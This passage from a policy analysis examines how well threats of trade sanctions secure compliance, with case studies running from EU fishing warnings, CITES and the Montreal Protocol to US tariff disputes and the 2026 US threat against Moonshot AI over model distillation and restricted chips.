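The most detailed evaluation is the EU IUU Coalition's *Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022), which covers Belize, Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Thailand. It found that the cards had their clearest effect on laws. It also found better enforcement and less illegal fishing, but attributed only part of that improvement to the cards. The coalition, made up of five environmental groups that support the card system, chose the four countries to illustrate positive change and did not compare them with similar countries that had received no card.

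Some of the best figures come from Thailand's record with the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission. In 2013 Thailand met 31% of its obligations on time and 40% in full. By 2020 it met 98% on time and 92% in full. These obligations include reporting catches, tracking boats and inspecting ports, so the figures show that officials changed their conduct, but they do not measure how much Thai boats were still catching illegally. In the Solomon Islands, the fisheries ministry more than doubled its number of officers in 2016, and people in government and industry attributed this largely to the EU's yellow card. No Solomon Islands boat was on an international list of illegal fishing vessels, but the EU had found no evidence of past cases either, so that measure had little room to improve.

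Belize's laws changed sooner than the behaviour of its boats. The country registered many foreign-owned boats for a fee, with little supervision. After the yellow card, it passed a stricter law on high-seas fishing and took the ship registry out of private hands. But the number of Belizean boats on international lists of illegal vessels rose from six to eight, and the Commission issued a red card. Belize did enough to come off the list of banned countries only after the ban was imposed.

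The prime minister said Belize would give up the registry if necessary to protect its "continued ability to export". The exporters' losses gave the government a reason to discipline the shipping business, much as the fears of Japan's trawler owners had put pressure on the country's whalers in 1984.

The European Court of Auditors found that 14 of the 27 countries that received cards sold little or no fish to the EU. The Commission defends these warnings by arguing that the countries register foreign boats without controlling them, and that the catch can reach Europe through other countries. But a boat can escape a red card by registering elsewhere and then sell its catch to the EU legally. A country that sells little fish to the EU may therefore lose mainly registration fees and reputation.

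Exporters can also look for a port with weaker checks. The EU IUU Coalition's *The impact of the IUU Regulation* (2018) found several cases in which high-risk imports shifted from one EU country to another after the exporting country received a yellow card. In 2019 national authorities refused 29 shipments, about one for every 10,000 certificates they received. The low rate could mean that little illegal fish reaches Europe or that inspectors miss most of it, and the second explanation is hard to rule out because checks differ widely between countries.

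Vietnam has been under warning longer than any other country in the table. HCSS (2025), a paper from a Dutch think tank, describes a "tremendous effort" to revise the country's laws since 2017. Tuoi Tre News reports that the warning stayed in place after four inspections because of gaps in enforcement, and that a fifth inspection followed in March 2026. In August the government approved another plan to get the warning lifted before the end of the year (Huyền Vy (2026), in *Vietnam targets removal of EU ‘yellow card’ on IUU fishing in 2026*).

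Bui, Ngo and Nguyen find in *Seafood Corporate Compliance* that most Vietnamese seafood firms, especially smaller ones, weigh the cost of obeying the rules against the cost of breaking them. A firm that breaks the rules keeps the profit, while the whole industry suffers from the European Commission's yellow card. The government therefore has to make violations expensive for each firm, which a new law does only if officials enforce it. The Commission deserves some credit for refusing to accept compliance that exists only on paper. Still, after nearly nine years without a red card, Vietnamese firms have reason to doubt that one is coming.

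### CITES and countries that cannot comply

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) can threaten a country's access to more markets than the EU or the United States can, because it asks all its members to act. Its committees look for exports that may endanger a species and give the exporting government recommendations and a deadline. CITES first offers technical help. If the problem continues, its Standing Committee can recommend that members suspend trade with the country, either in one species or in every species the treaty covers. Each member then applies the suspension through its own permits and customs checks.

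The committee uses this power often. Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet* lists measures from a single meeting, including those against trade in grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of Congo, seahorses from Guinea and Senegal, and chameleons from three other African countries. Another 14 countries had 60 days to file overdue annual reports or face sanctions. Warnings over paperwork have an advantage because the demand is easy to meet and everyone can see whether the country has met it.

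CITES asked more of governments on ivory, requesting that the countries most involved in the illegal trade draw up and carry out national action plans. tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking* quotes the committee's chair calling the plans one of the treaty's most successful initiatives. Some countries had substantially completed their plans, but 14 had not. The committee had also recommended suspending trade with three of the key countries, so the progress does not show what warnings alone can do.

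CITES publishes figures on open cases, but these do not show how often countries comply after a warning or suspension. In January 2018, CITES listed 66 recommended suspensions, each for one species from one country. A later update, CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*, counted 91 cases under review, 67 for animals and 24 for plants. Countries leave these lists once they satisfy the committee, and can otherwise stay on them for decades.

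The oldest cases show why suspensions can fail. CITES found that some had lasted more than 10 years, and some more than 20. Of 24 countries suspended for over two years, only four had laws that generally met the treaty's requirements, and five had filed no annual report since 2010. Governments often told CITES that they wanted to resume trade but lacked the money or expertise to meet its conditions, a problem that a harsher sanction would not solve.

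### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a threat of trade restrictions with a way to pay for compliance. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Article 4 required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. In 1993 members also began to ban imports from non-members of refrigerators, air conditioners and some other products containing CFCs. A country could avoid these restrictions by joining the treaty or by showing that it already kept to the treaty's limits.

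Without the ban, CFC producers could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the chemicals back to members. Enforcing it therefore protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer, which made the threat easy to believe.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade ban, cheaper substitutes and foreign funding could each explain this result.

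Substitutes explain the rich countries' behaviour better than the trade ban does. Those countries wrote the ban, so it can hardly have frightened them into joining. Their chemical companies were already working on alternatives, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company with a substitute to sell can gain from a ban on the old product.

Funding was probably what persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. Both stayed out at first and demanded help with the cost of new technology. In June 1990 members agreed to set up a three-year fund of $160 million, and to add $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The timing supports this explanation, but both countries also joined before the 1993 export ban, so the trade threat may also have influenced them.

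South Korea and Taiwan offer a better test of the trade threat. South Korea exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and did not depend on the fund. It joined in February 1992, before the ban on products began. Taiwan could neither join the treaty nor draw on the fund, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, yet it adopted the treaty's limits. The prospect of losing export markets explains both decisions better than aid does. Members never imposed the ban they had considered on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, because they decided in 1993 that it was not feasible.

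The claim that the trade ban led countries to join therefore holds best for exporters that received no aid. Elsewhere, substitutes and money reduced the cost of complying (*c* in the earlier calculation), so a smaller expected penalty was enough.

The treaty's members used the same combination on countries that fell behind. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted where Russia could export the chemicals and tied foreign funding to its progress. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it took the money and ended CFC production in 2000.

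### The airline carbon rule of 2012

The European Union had less success when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. A 2008 law required every airline using an EU airport to hold permits, from January 2012, for the carbon dioxide from the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. Airlines would get most of the permits free. An airline that handed in too few would owe €100 for each missing tonne, and persistent offenders could lose the right to fly to Europe. The first permits for foreign flights were due in April 2013, so governments had more than a year to react before any airline could face a penalty.

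American airlines challenged the law, but the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011, reasoning that the EU could set conditions for airlines that chose to land there. Foreign governments saw the law as a European charge on their airlines' flights over other countries and the open ocean. Most estimates put the cost at only a few euros per passenger, and the governments objected mainly to the EU's claim of authority.

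In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval. Later that month, officials from more than 20 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures, ranging from legal action to new charges on European airlines. Airbus said that China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. In March, Airbus and several European airlines warned their governments of a trade conflict.

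The threat still had some effect on the airlines. Nearly all, including the American ones, reported their 2011 emissions as the law required, but eight Chinese and two Indian airlines did not. Their governments had told them not to cooperate, so they faced a European penalty if they refused and trouble with their own governments if they complied. A state that hosts AI developers or data centres could put those companies in the same position. A foreign threat aimed only at the companies might then fail even if they would prefer to comply.

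On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, while keeping it in force for flights within Europe. It cited new progress at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, and wanted to give ICAO time to agree on a global scheme. Two weeks later President Obama signed a law that allowed his transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part in the European system.

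In 2016, ICAO adopted a scheme under which airlines offset some of the growth in their international emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. The European threat may have hastened that agreement, since governments had discussed the subject for more than a decade without result. But the scheme was much weaker than the rule it replaced and did not meet the EU's demands.

### What the airline rule lacked

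Clear terms and a promise of relief were evidently not enough to make a threat effective. The airline rule had a precise demand, a date and a fixed penalty, and it offered an exemption for flights from countries with equivalent measures of their own. Most of the fishing warnings were less definite, and their deadlines kept changing.

The targets' ability to retaliate mattered more. China could delay aircraft orders, whereas Belize had little that Europe needed. The EU also warned fishing countries a few at a time, so they had no common deadline to organise against, while the airline rule gave China, India, Russia and the United States the same grievance on the same day. The European Commission seems to recognise the risk of retaliation in fishing too. It deals with China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, through a working group and has not given it a card. The cards therefore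 succeed partly because of which countries the Commission chooses to warn.

The carded countries also had less to concede in principle than China and India did. International law already required them to control boats under their flags, so Thailand could reform its fisheries without accepting that the EU had any right to govern them. CITES and the Montreal Protocol likewise relied on rules that governments had negotiated together. China and India had never agreed to the airline charge, and paying it would have meant accepting the EU's authority over flights far outside its airspace.

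EU industries had opposing interests in enforcement. A ban on another country's fish does little harm to European fishing companies and may reduce the competition they face. Airbus and the European airlines, by contrast, expected the carbon rule to lead to lost orders and retaliation, and they lobbied against it before any foreign airline had paid a fine.

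## Tariff threats and trade disputes

A government can threaten tariffs on goods unrelated to its complaint, so it can use the threat against almost any foreign policy. The main American law for this purpose is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The United States has used it in disputes over film distribution, patents and car parts, and more recently over digital taxes and chip subsidies.

### How a Section 301 case proceeds

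A Section 301 case can start with a complaint from an American company to the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that conducts trade negotiations, or the office can open one itself. It must then ask the foreign government for talks. If the talks fail and a trade agreement covers the matter, the office must use that agreement's dispute procedure, according to *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

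The office then investigates and makes a finding, usually within 12 months of opening the case. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the office must act if the foreign policy breaks a trade agreement or is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce. If the policy is only "unreasonable or discriminatory", the office may decline to act. The recent findings on foreign industrial policy fall into this second category, so a target may still avoid a tariff.

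Before acting, the Office of the US Trade Representative can publish a list of goods or proposed tariff rates and invite comments. An exporter whose product is listed has a reason to lobby its government. Morgan Lewis' *Section 301 of the Trade Act* notes that action is due within 30 days of the finding, though the office can delay it to allow a settlement. The office can also accept a binding agreement instead of imposing a tariff, with the target either ending the policy or compensating the United States.

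The target of a tariff can comply, endure it or retaliate. By the mid-1990s the European Community had retaliated in two disputes and Canada in one. *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions* (Elliott and Richardson, 1997) reports that the United States had never responded with a further round of retaliation.

### What predicted success

Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assessed the Section 301 cases that ended between 1975 and 1993. They judged the law reasonably effective in the mid- and late 1980s, although most cases brought American exporters no large gains. Elliott and Richardson later extended the sample from 72 cases to 87 and checked whether targets had kept their promises.

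Twelve of the 87 cases produced no agreement. In another 30, the target signed an agreement but never implemented it or later reversed it. The target delivered on some of the issues in 34 cases and on substantially all of them in 11. Counting these last two groups as successes gives a success rate of 52%, compared with about half in the original 72 cases. Counting every signed agreement as a success would give 86%.

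A success rate near half is hard to interpret because either strong or weak threats could produce it. Elliott and Richardson cite a standard argument that plaintiffs tend not to bring lawsuits they expect to lose and defendants who expect to lose settle early, so the remaining disputes are those either side could win.

In successful cases, the target's exports to the United States averaged 8.2% of its national income, against 4.7% in failures. Targets also gave way more often if they sold the United States far more than they bought from it. Both results are consistent with Walentek and colleagues' finding that threats work better when the sanction would cost the target more.

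The type of demand mattered even more. Washington succeeded in 20 of 27 cases (74%) over quotas, tariffs and other border barriers to goods, but in only 25 of 60 (42%) over other policies. Elliott and Richardson suggest that border barriers are simpler and that targets see complaints about them as more legitimate. Most demands likely to arise over AI concern domestic rules, such as whether data centres must check their customers, so 42% is probably the better guide.

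Explicit threats, including published lists of goods, made no detectable difference in Section 301 cases. Elliott and Richardson think the threats may have stiffened resistance. Officials may also have published lists mainly when quiet talks were already failing. Tariffs may still have mattered, because every Section 301 case carries the possibility of one, even without an explicit threat.

The model was also wrong about some prominent cases. It predicted an 89% chance of success in the dispute over Japan's market for cars and car parts. The United States and Japan reached an agreement in June 1995, but Elliott and Richardson graded the case a failure because the results were modest and the dispute was likely to recur.

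### The Special 301 list

Congress also requires USTR to publish a yearly report, Special 301, on countries that give American intellectual property too little protection. The report resembles a certification of non-compliance because it officially names a country and can lead to a Section 301 investigation, but imposes nothing by itself. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business outlet, reported that USTR gave Vietnam its most serious label, "priority foreign country", in April 2026 and that an investigation followed.

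Elliott and Richardson found little difference between the results of intellectual-property cases and those of older kinds of trade dispute. In their examples, governments did not quickly do what they had promised. Taiwan reached an agreement on copyright in June 1992 but took another 18 months to pass the necessary laws and enforce them adequately. Brazil's government promised new patent and copyright laws in 1994, but its congress missed the deadlines for both.

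After American drug companies complained in 1988, Chile adopted a better patent law with only slight delays, and Elliott and Richardson found no recorded complaints about enforcement. Chile still stayed on the lowest Special 301 watch list because the US government now wanted additional protection. A country in Chile's position learns that complying may lead to more demands.

### Settlement before a ruling

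Section 301 cases became less common after the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with its own system for settling disputes. Schwarzenberg (2020), in *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, counts 130 cases since 1974, only 35 of them since 1995.

Many WTO disputes end before the panel of experts hearing the case has ruled, even though the WTO cannot force the losing side to comply. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2000) explains early settlement as bargaining under these conditions. An adverse ruling can embarrass a government, help its opponents at home and encourage other countries to complain. A government that expects to lose can avoid these harms by conceding beforehand. After the ruling, they can no longer be avoided, and the complainant has little left to threaten except retaliation.

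WTO rules also limit retaliation to the trade harm that the complainant suffers, excluding losses from the years of litigation. Suppose a forbidden policy is worth 40 a year to the target and retaliation would cost it 50 a year. If retaliation could begin at once, the target would do better to drop the policy. If litigation takes three years, the target can keep the policy until the day before retaliation starts, gaining 120 and losing nothing. If retaliation would cost only 30 a year, the target would still gain by keeping the policy after retaliation starts.

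Antigua and Barbuda won its WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. In 2007, arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, but the WTO did not formally authorise it until 2013. The United States had little reason to fear a sanction of that size.

The WTO's dispute system weakened in December 2019, when its appeals body no longer had enough members to hear cases. A losing government could then appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. This also made it less risky for a powerful country to bypass the WTO. The Congressional Research Service notes that trading partners can challenge unilateral Section 301 tariffs at the WTO, but a successful challenge would lead to the same slow remedy.

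### The threats of 2025 and 2026

The table includes threats made under other American laws and in tax legislation, because the targets faced them in the same negotiations.

| Dispute | American threat | What the target did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital tax, June 2025 | End of trade talks and a new tariff | Withdrew the tax | Further demands, then new tariffs and bans |
| G7 and the global minimum tax, June 2025 | Higher US taxes on foreign investors | Agreed to exempt American companies | Congress dropped the tax, but Republican leaders reserved the right to revive it |
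| EU digital rules, August 2025 and July 2026 | Tariffs and limits on chip exports | Continued to fine American companies | Campaigners still urging action in October 2026 |
| China's chip industry, December 2025 | Higher tariff from June 2027 | Rejected the finding | A separate tariff proposed in November 2026 |
| Taiwan's chip exports, January 2026 | Wider chip tariffs | Promised investment | A separate tariff proposed in November 2026 |

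Canada made the clearest concession. Its digital services tax would have taken 3% of what large technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta earned from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025 President Trump ended trade talks over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff within a week. Prime Minister Mark Carney withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payment was due. *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he did so to restart the talks. The timing and Carney's explanation are strong evidence that the threat caused the withdrawal.

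The United States kept up the pressure after the concession. In June 2026 Canada also moved to drop a requirement that streaming companies help pay for Canadian programmes. The United States still objected to the underlying law, and Carney gave this as one reason for ending the talks in August. On 8 September Trump banned some Canadian products and put new tariffs on others, according to AM800 CKLW's *Trump says Canada ‘dying’ to make trade deal* (2026).

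Carney said that month that he would not restore either measure, but Canada's position on streaming has since become less clear. HeadTopics' *Government Won't Clarify if Streamers Must Pay for Canadian Content in Future* reports that his office would not say whether the payments had ended permanently, and that his culture minister wanted streamers to invest a minimum amount directly in Canadian programmes. Canada has less reason to maintain a concession if it got little in return.

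### The "revenge tax"

In the same week of June 2025, the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies made a concession on tax. A bill before Congress, which critics called the "revenge tax", would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair. These taxes included digital services taxes and part of the global minimum tax, an international agreement under which a country can collect extra tax from a multinational that pays too little elsewhere.

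On 26 June the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding with the G7 and asked Congress to remove the provision, which it did. Two days later, the G7 said in a statement that American multinationals would be exempt from the main parts of the minimum tax. In January 2026 the much larger group of countries that negotiates tax rules at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the exemption, although governments still had to put it into their own laws.

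Congress dropped the tax before the other governments had changed anything. Senior Republicans kept some leverage by saying they would act if those governments delayed. But the arrangement did not settle the dispute over digital taxes. Trump threatened Canada, a G7 member, over its digital tax on the day between Bessent's announcement and the G7 statement.

### Europe's digital rules

Two months later, Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes or rules he saw as aimed at American technology companies. The Cypriot newspaper Philenews (2025) reported that he had in mind both tariffs and limits on exports of technology and semiconductors. A host state could therefore meet every American demand about chip smuggling and still lose its chip supply over a digital tax, which would make complying with those demands less attractive.

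The EU continued to enforce its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers. It had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for limiting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to change its conduct, according to Yicai.

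American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 case over the EU's digital laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later, on 24 July, Trump said that the United States would investigate the EU over the fines (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026), and he threatened tariffs unless it reversed them. In October a Washington campaign group was still paying for advertisements urging him to follow through, according to the conservative outlet RedState (*Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech*, 2026).

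The threats of 2025 evidently did not stop EU enforcement, but they may have softened it. Google's fine was far below the legal maximum of 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The amount alone doesn't show that the threats had an effect, because the EU could have had other reasons for a modest fine.

Threats over European digital taxes have had mixed results. France has taxed large digital companies since 2019, and an American investigation of that tax ended without tariffs in force. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped the tax. He also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

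That November, European Council President António Costa proposed an EU-wide levy, with support from France, Italy, Spain and Denmark. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that the US State Department repeated its opposition to the idea. The EU can adopt such a tax only if all its members agree, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant. An American threat could therefore stop the levy by persuading just one government to veto it. But Ireland had its own objection, that the levy would harm Europe's competitiveness, so an Irish veto would not prove that the threat had worked.

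Economic dependence helps explain why Canada gave way and the EU did not. Canada sent roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, while the EU has a larger economy, exports to more varied markets and is better able to retaliate. Canada also had less to undo, because it had not yet collected the tax.

### A chip tariff set at zero

On 23 December 2025, a year after the investigation began, the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China was using unfair methods to dominate the semiconductor industry, including heavy state support and labour practices that held down wages. USTR set a new tariff on Chinese semiconductors at 0%, to rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate it would announce at least 30 days beforehand. TRT World's *US delays China chip tariffs until 2027 despite 'unfair' practices* reports that China rejected the finding and that USTR did not answer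 a question about the 18-month delay.

Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* suggests that the zero rate was meant to avoid disrupting the one-year trade truce the US and China had agreed in November 2025. Trump could later choose a rate in response to the truce's expiry. The deferred tariff may therefore be more useful as leverage in the wider trade talks than as a way to change China's chip policy.

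The threatened tariff increase is a weak threat over chip policy. China does not know how large the tariff will be, and the finding covers so many practices that it would be hard to tell what counted as compliance. The same goods already faced a 50% tariff, so an increase would affect trade that had probably already shrunk. Earlier tariffs on China also had limited success. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official review in 2024 found that they had led China to take some steps on forced technology transfer, but that many of the practices had persisted or worsened.

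### New tariffs for governments that had settled

Taiwan made a more concrete offer over chips. On 14 January 2026, Trump ordered a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced semiconductors under Section 232, a national-security law, and raised the prospect of much broader tariffs after negotiations. A day later, the Commerce Department announced that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that Taiwan would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The agreement tied tariff relief to the factories that the companies planned and completed (Okun, 2026, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*). This gave Washington some protection against companies promising investments that they didn't carry out.

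Ten months later Taiwan faced another threat. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's tariffs under an emergency-powers law in February 2026, and his administration began to rebuild them under Section 301. On 25 November USTR found that Taiwan and 13 other economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harmed American commerce. It proposed tariffs on nearly all their goods, with exemptions for certain products.

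Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists two proposed rates for most of the 14 economies. Tariffs on goods from Taiwan and South Korea would be up to 15%, or up to 25% if USTR considered their existing commitments unsatisfactory. The equivalent rates would be up to 18% or 25% for Malaysia and up to 15% or 20% for Japan. Singapore and Vietnam had no finalised agreement, so they faced initial rates of 20% and 35% respectively, which USTR might reduce to 10% and 20% if they signed one.

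Malaysia would face tariffs of up to 18% even if it kept its commitments, so the tariff incentive to comply is only the 7 percentage points it would save.

These proposals were partly consistent with Washington's earlier promises. Most of the proposed rates were close to those the governments had paid before the court ruling, and Taiwan's fell from 20% to 15%, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*. The European Commission also expected Washington to respect the 15% ceiling the two sides had agreed in 2025, the Cypriot newspaper Politis (2026) reported.

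The higher rates also have a practical justification, because many targets of earlier Section 301 cases signed agreements but did not carry them out. Washington made such a complaint about Brazil on the same day. It proposed new tariffs on Brazilian aircraft and changes to those on sugar, citing insufficient reforms on digital trade and other matters, according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026).

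To a target, a warning to keep an old promise can look much like a demand for a new one, especially when the government making the threat alone decides what is satisfactory. None of the 14 proposed tariffs had taken effect by early December 2026. USTR set a deadline of 5 January 2027 for comments and planned to start hearings on 25 January, so the targeted governments still had time to offer more or prepare to retaliate.

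## Why targets resist: Chinese AI developers and the threat of July 2026

When Canada withdrew its digital tax, it gave up revenue that it could raise in other ways. An AI developer that gives in to a foreign demand may lose more, including its competitive position. If it has to do without some of its training data or computing power, its next model comes out later, and customers and investors may move to a rival in the meantime.

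In the earlier calculation, a target does better to concede when the cost of complying, *c*, is smaller than the expected penalty for refusing, (*p* − *q*) × *s*. If *v* is the value of staying in the race, the condition becomes

*c* + *v* < (*p* − *q*) × *s*

If *p* − *q* is 0.5 and the sanction would cost the target 100, the expected penalty is 50. If the ordinary cost of complying is 20, a target with *v* = 20 loses 40 by complying and so concedes, while a target with *v* = 40 would lose 60 and so resists. Stockpiling chips can also lead a target to resist. If it cuts the cost of the sanction to 70, the expected penalty falls to 35, and even a target with *v* = 20 resists.

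The size of *v* depends partly on what is demanded of the developer. Publishing safety tests might hardly slow it down, while giving up half its chips could ruin it. *v* also depends on how long the developer thinks it can lag behind before its customers leave. Outsiders can only guess this from what the developer pays and the risks it takes.

### The accusation and the threat

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its AI model Kimi K3 and said it had narrowed the gap with the leading systems of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. US officials believed it had done so partly through distillation, the common technique of training one model on the outputs of another. The officials say they object only to large-scale extraction that amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to the South African technology site TechCentral.

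On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Chinese firms against covert distillation on an industrial scale. He wrote that if it crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026).

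Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. The following Monday, China's commerce ministry said the American threats had no factual or legal basis and accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed Chinese interests.

Bessent's warning had no deadline. He did not explain where distillation becomes theft, or what an accused company could do to clear itself. Kratsios had named Moonshot, but in a social media post rather than a formal finding that the company could answer.

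If the accusation was true, Moonshot could comply by giving up a cheap source of training data, and its reluctance to do so would depend on *v*. If the accusation was false, Moonshot was already complying, and nothing it did would change the risk of a sanction, because the decision would depend on what US officials believed. In either case, outsiders would see Moonshot deny the accusation and carry on as before.

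Anthropic's records give the accusation some support. In February, the company said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its Claude models to Moonshot, many of them through fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and the figure does not show how much of K3's performance came from Claude.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

A month earlier, the press had reported that Washington was holding back sanctions of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), in 2025 a committee of US government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not listed them. It had added no one to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, had sought to avoid listing Chinese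 companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

A developer that read this had good reason to set *p* well below what Bessent's words implied, but above zero. In March 2025 the department had listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of the computer maker Inspur, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

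American business was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop the distillation of their models, but Nvidia's chief executive argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. As in the yearly debates over China's trade status, Beijing could follow the disagreement in the American press.

Moonshot also had less to lose from a listing than an ordinary technology company, because the United States already barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. A listing could still restrict Moonshot's access to American software and cloud services, but the company could rent chips from data centres in other countries. Financial sanctions might have hurt it more, because it was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027.

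Even specialists can disagree about what a listing does. After the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed in November, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would have essentially no effect on the firm's ability to buy Nvidia chips. The department had left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, noting that other rules already covered the chips and that officials would now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default. A company told only that a listing is "on the table" can't know whether it would include the extra designation.

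Some members of Congress wanted a more formal threat. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would have the Commerce Department investigate the extraction of American models and publish a list of the companies responsible. If later assessments found companies responsible, a committee would have to vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. Like the Pelly Amendment, the bill would require officials to reach a decision but not to impose a sanction.

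### What Moonshot reportedly did next

A successful threat might have led Moonshot to stop seeking restricted chips, change how it gathered training data or make a promise to Washington. Press reports suggest it did none of these things. Most of these reports rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot has disputed or declined to confirm the most important ones.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg saw. According to these documents, Moonshot signed a contract in August to rent 32 servers in western China with Nvidia's B300 chips, which companies may not sell to China without a US licence. The contract was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), roughly 350% above the American rate by Bloomberg's estimate. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.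 Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

If the documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed within weeks of the threat to pay about $50 million more than an American customer would have paid. This suggests a high *v*, since a company that could wait would be unlikely to pay so much extra. The price also reflects how scarce the chips are in China.

Moonshot also looked for computing power in Europe. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, which summarises a CNBC report, says that the talks covered clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. One of CNBC's sources said the talks took place after the White House had made its accusation. American law did not yet restrict such rentals, as Hess (2026) noted at the time in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The talks suggest that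 the July threat had not persuaded Moonshot to do without American chips, though they did not openly defy any rule.

In October Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro at a lower price than K3, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026).

The evidence on distillation is thinner. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to distill (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is correct, Moonshot changed its sources but continued the practice that Bessent had threatened to punish.

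In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. Its February count of 3.4 million covered only Moonshot, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation since then, so the higher figure does not show that distillation increased.

The threat may still have deterred companies that no official had accused. A developer that dropped a plan to distil an American model would have had no reason to announce it.

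Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek appears to have been added to the Entity List by late November. That month's listings covered only Megaspeed, its affiliates and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic has accused Alibaba, among other companies, of distillation. But the listings did not carry out the July threat, because the stated reason for them was the risk of chip diversion, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.

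### The export rule of November

The US government also restricted Moonshot's computing power through the licence requirement for foreign data centres that took effect on 19 November. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. Bessent's department, the Treasury, had thus helped to push the measure through while the Commerce Department was avoiding new listings.

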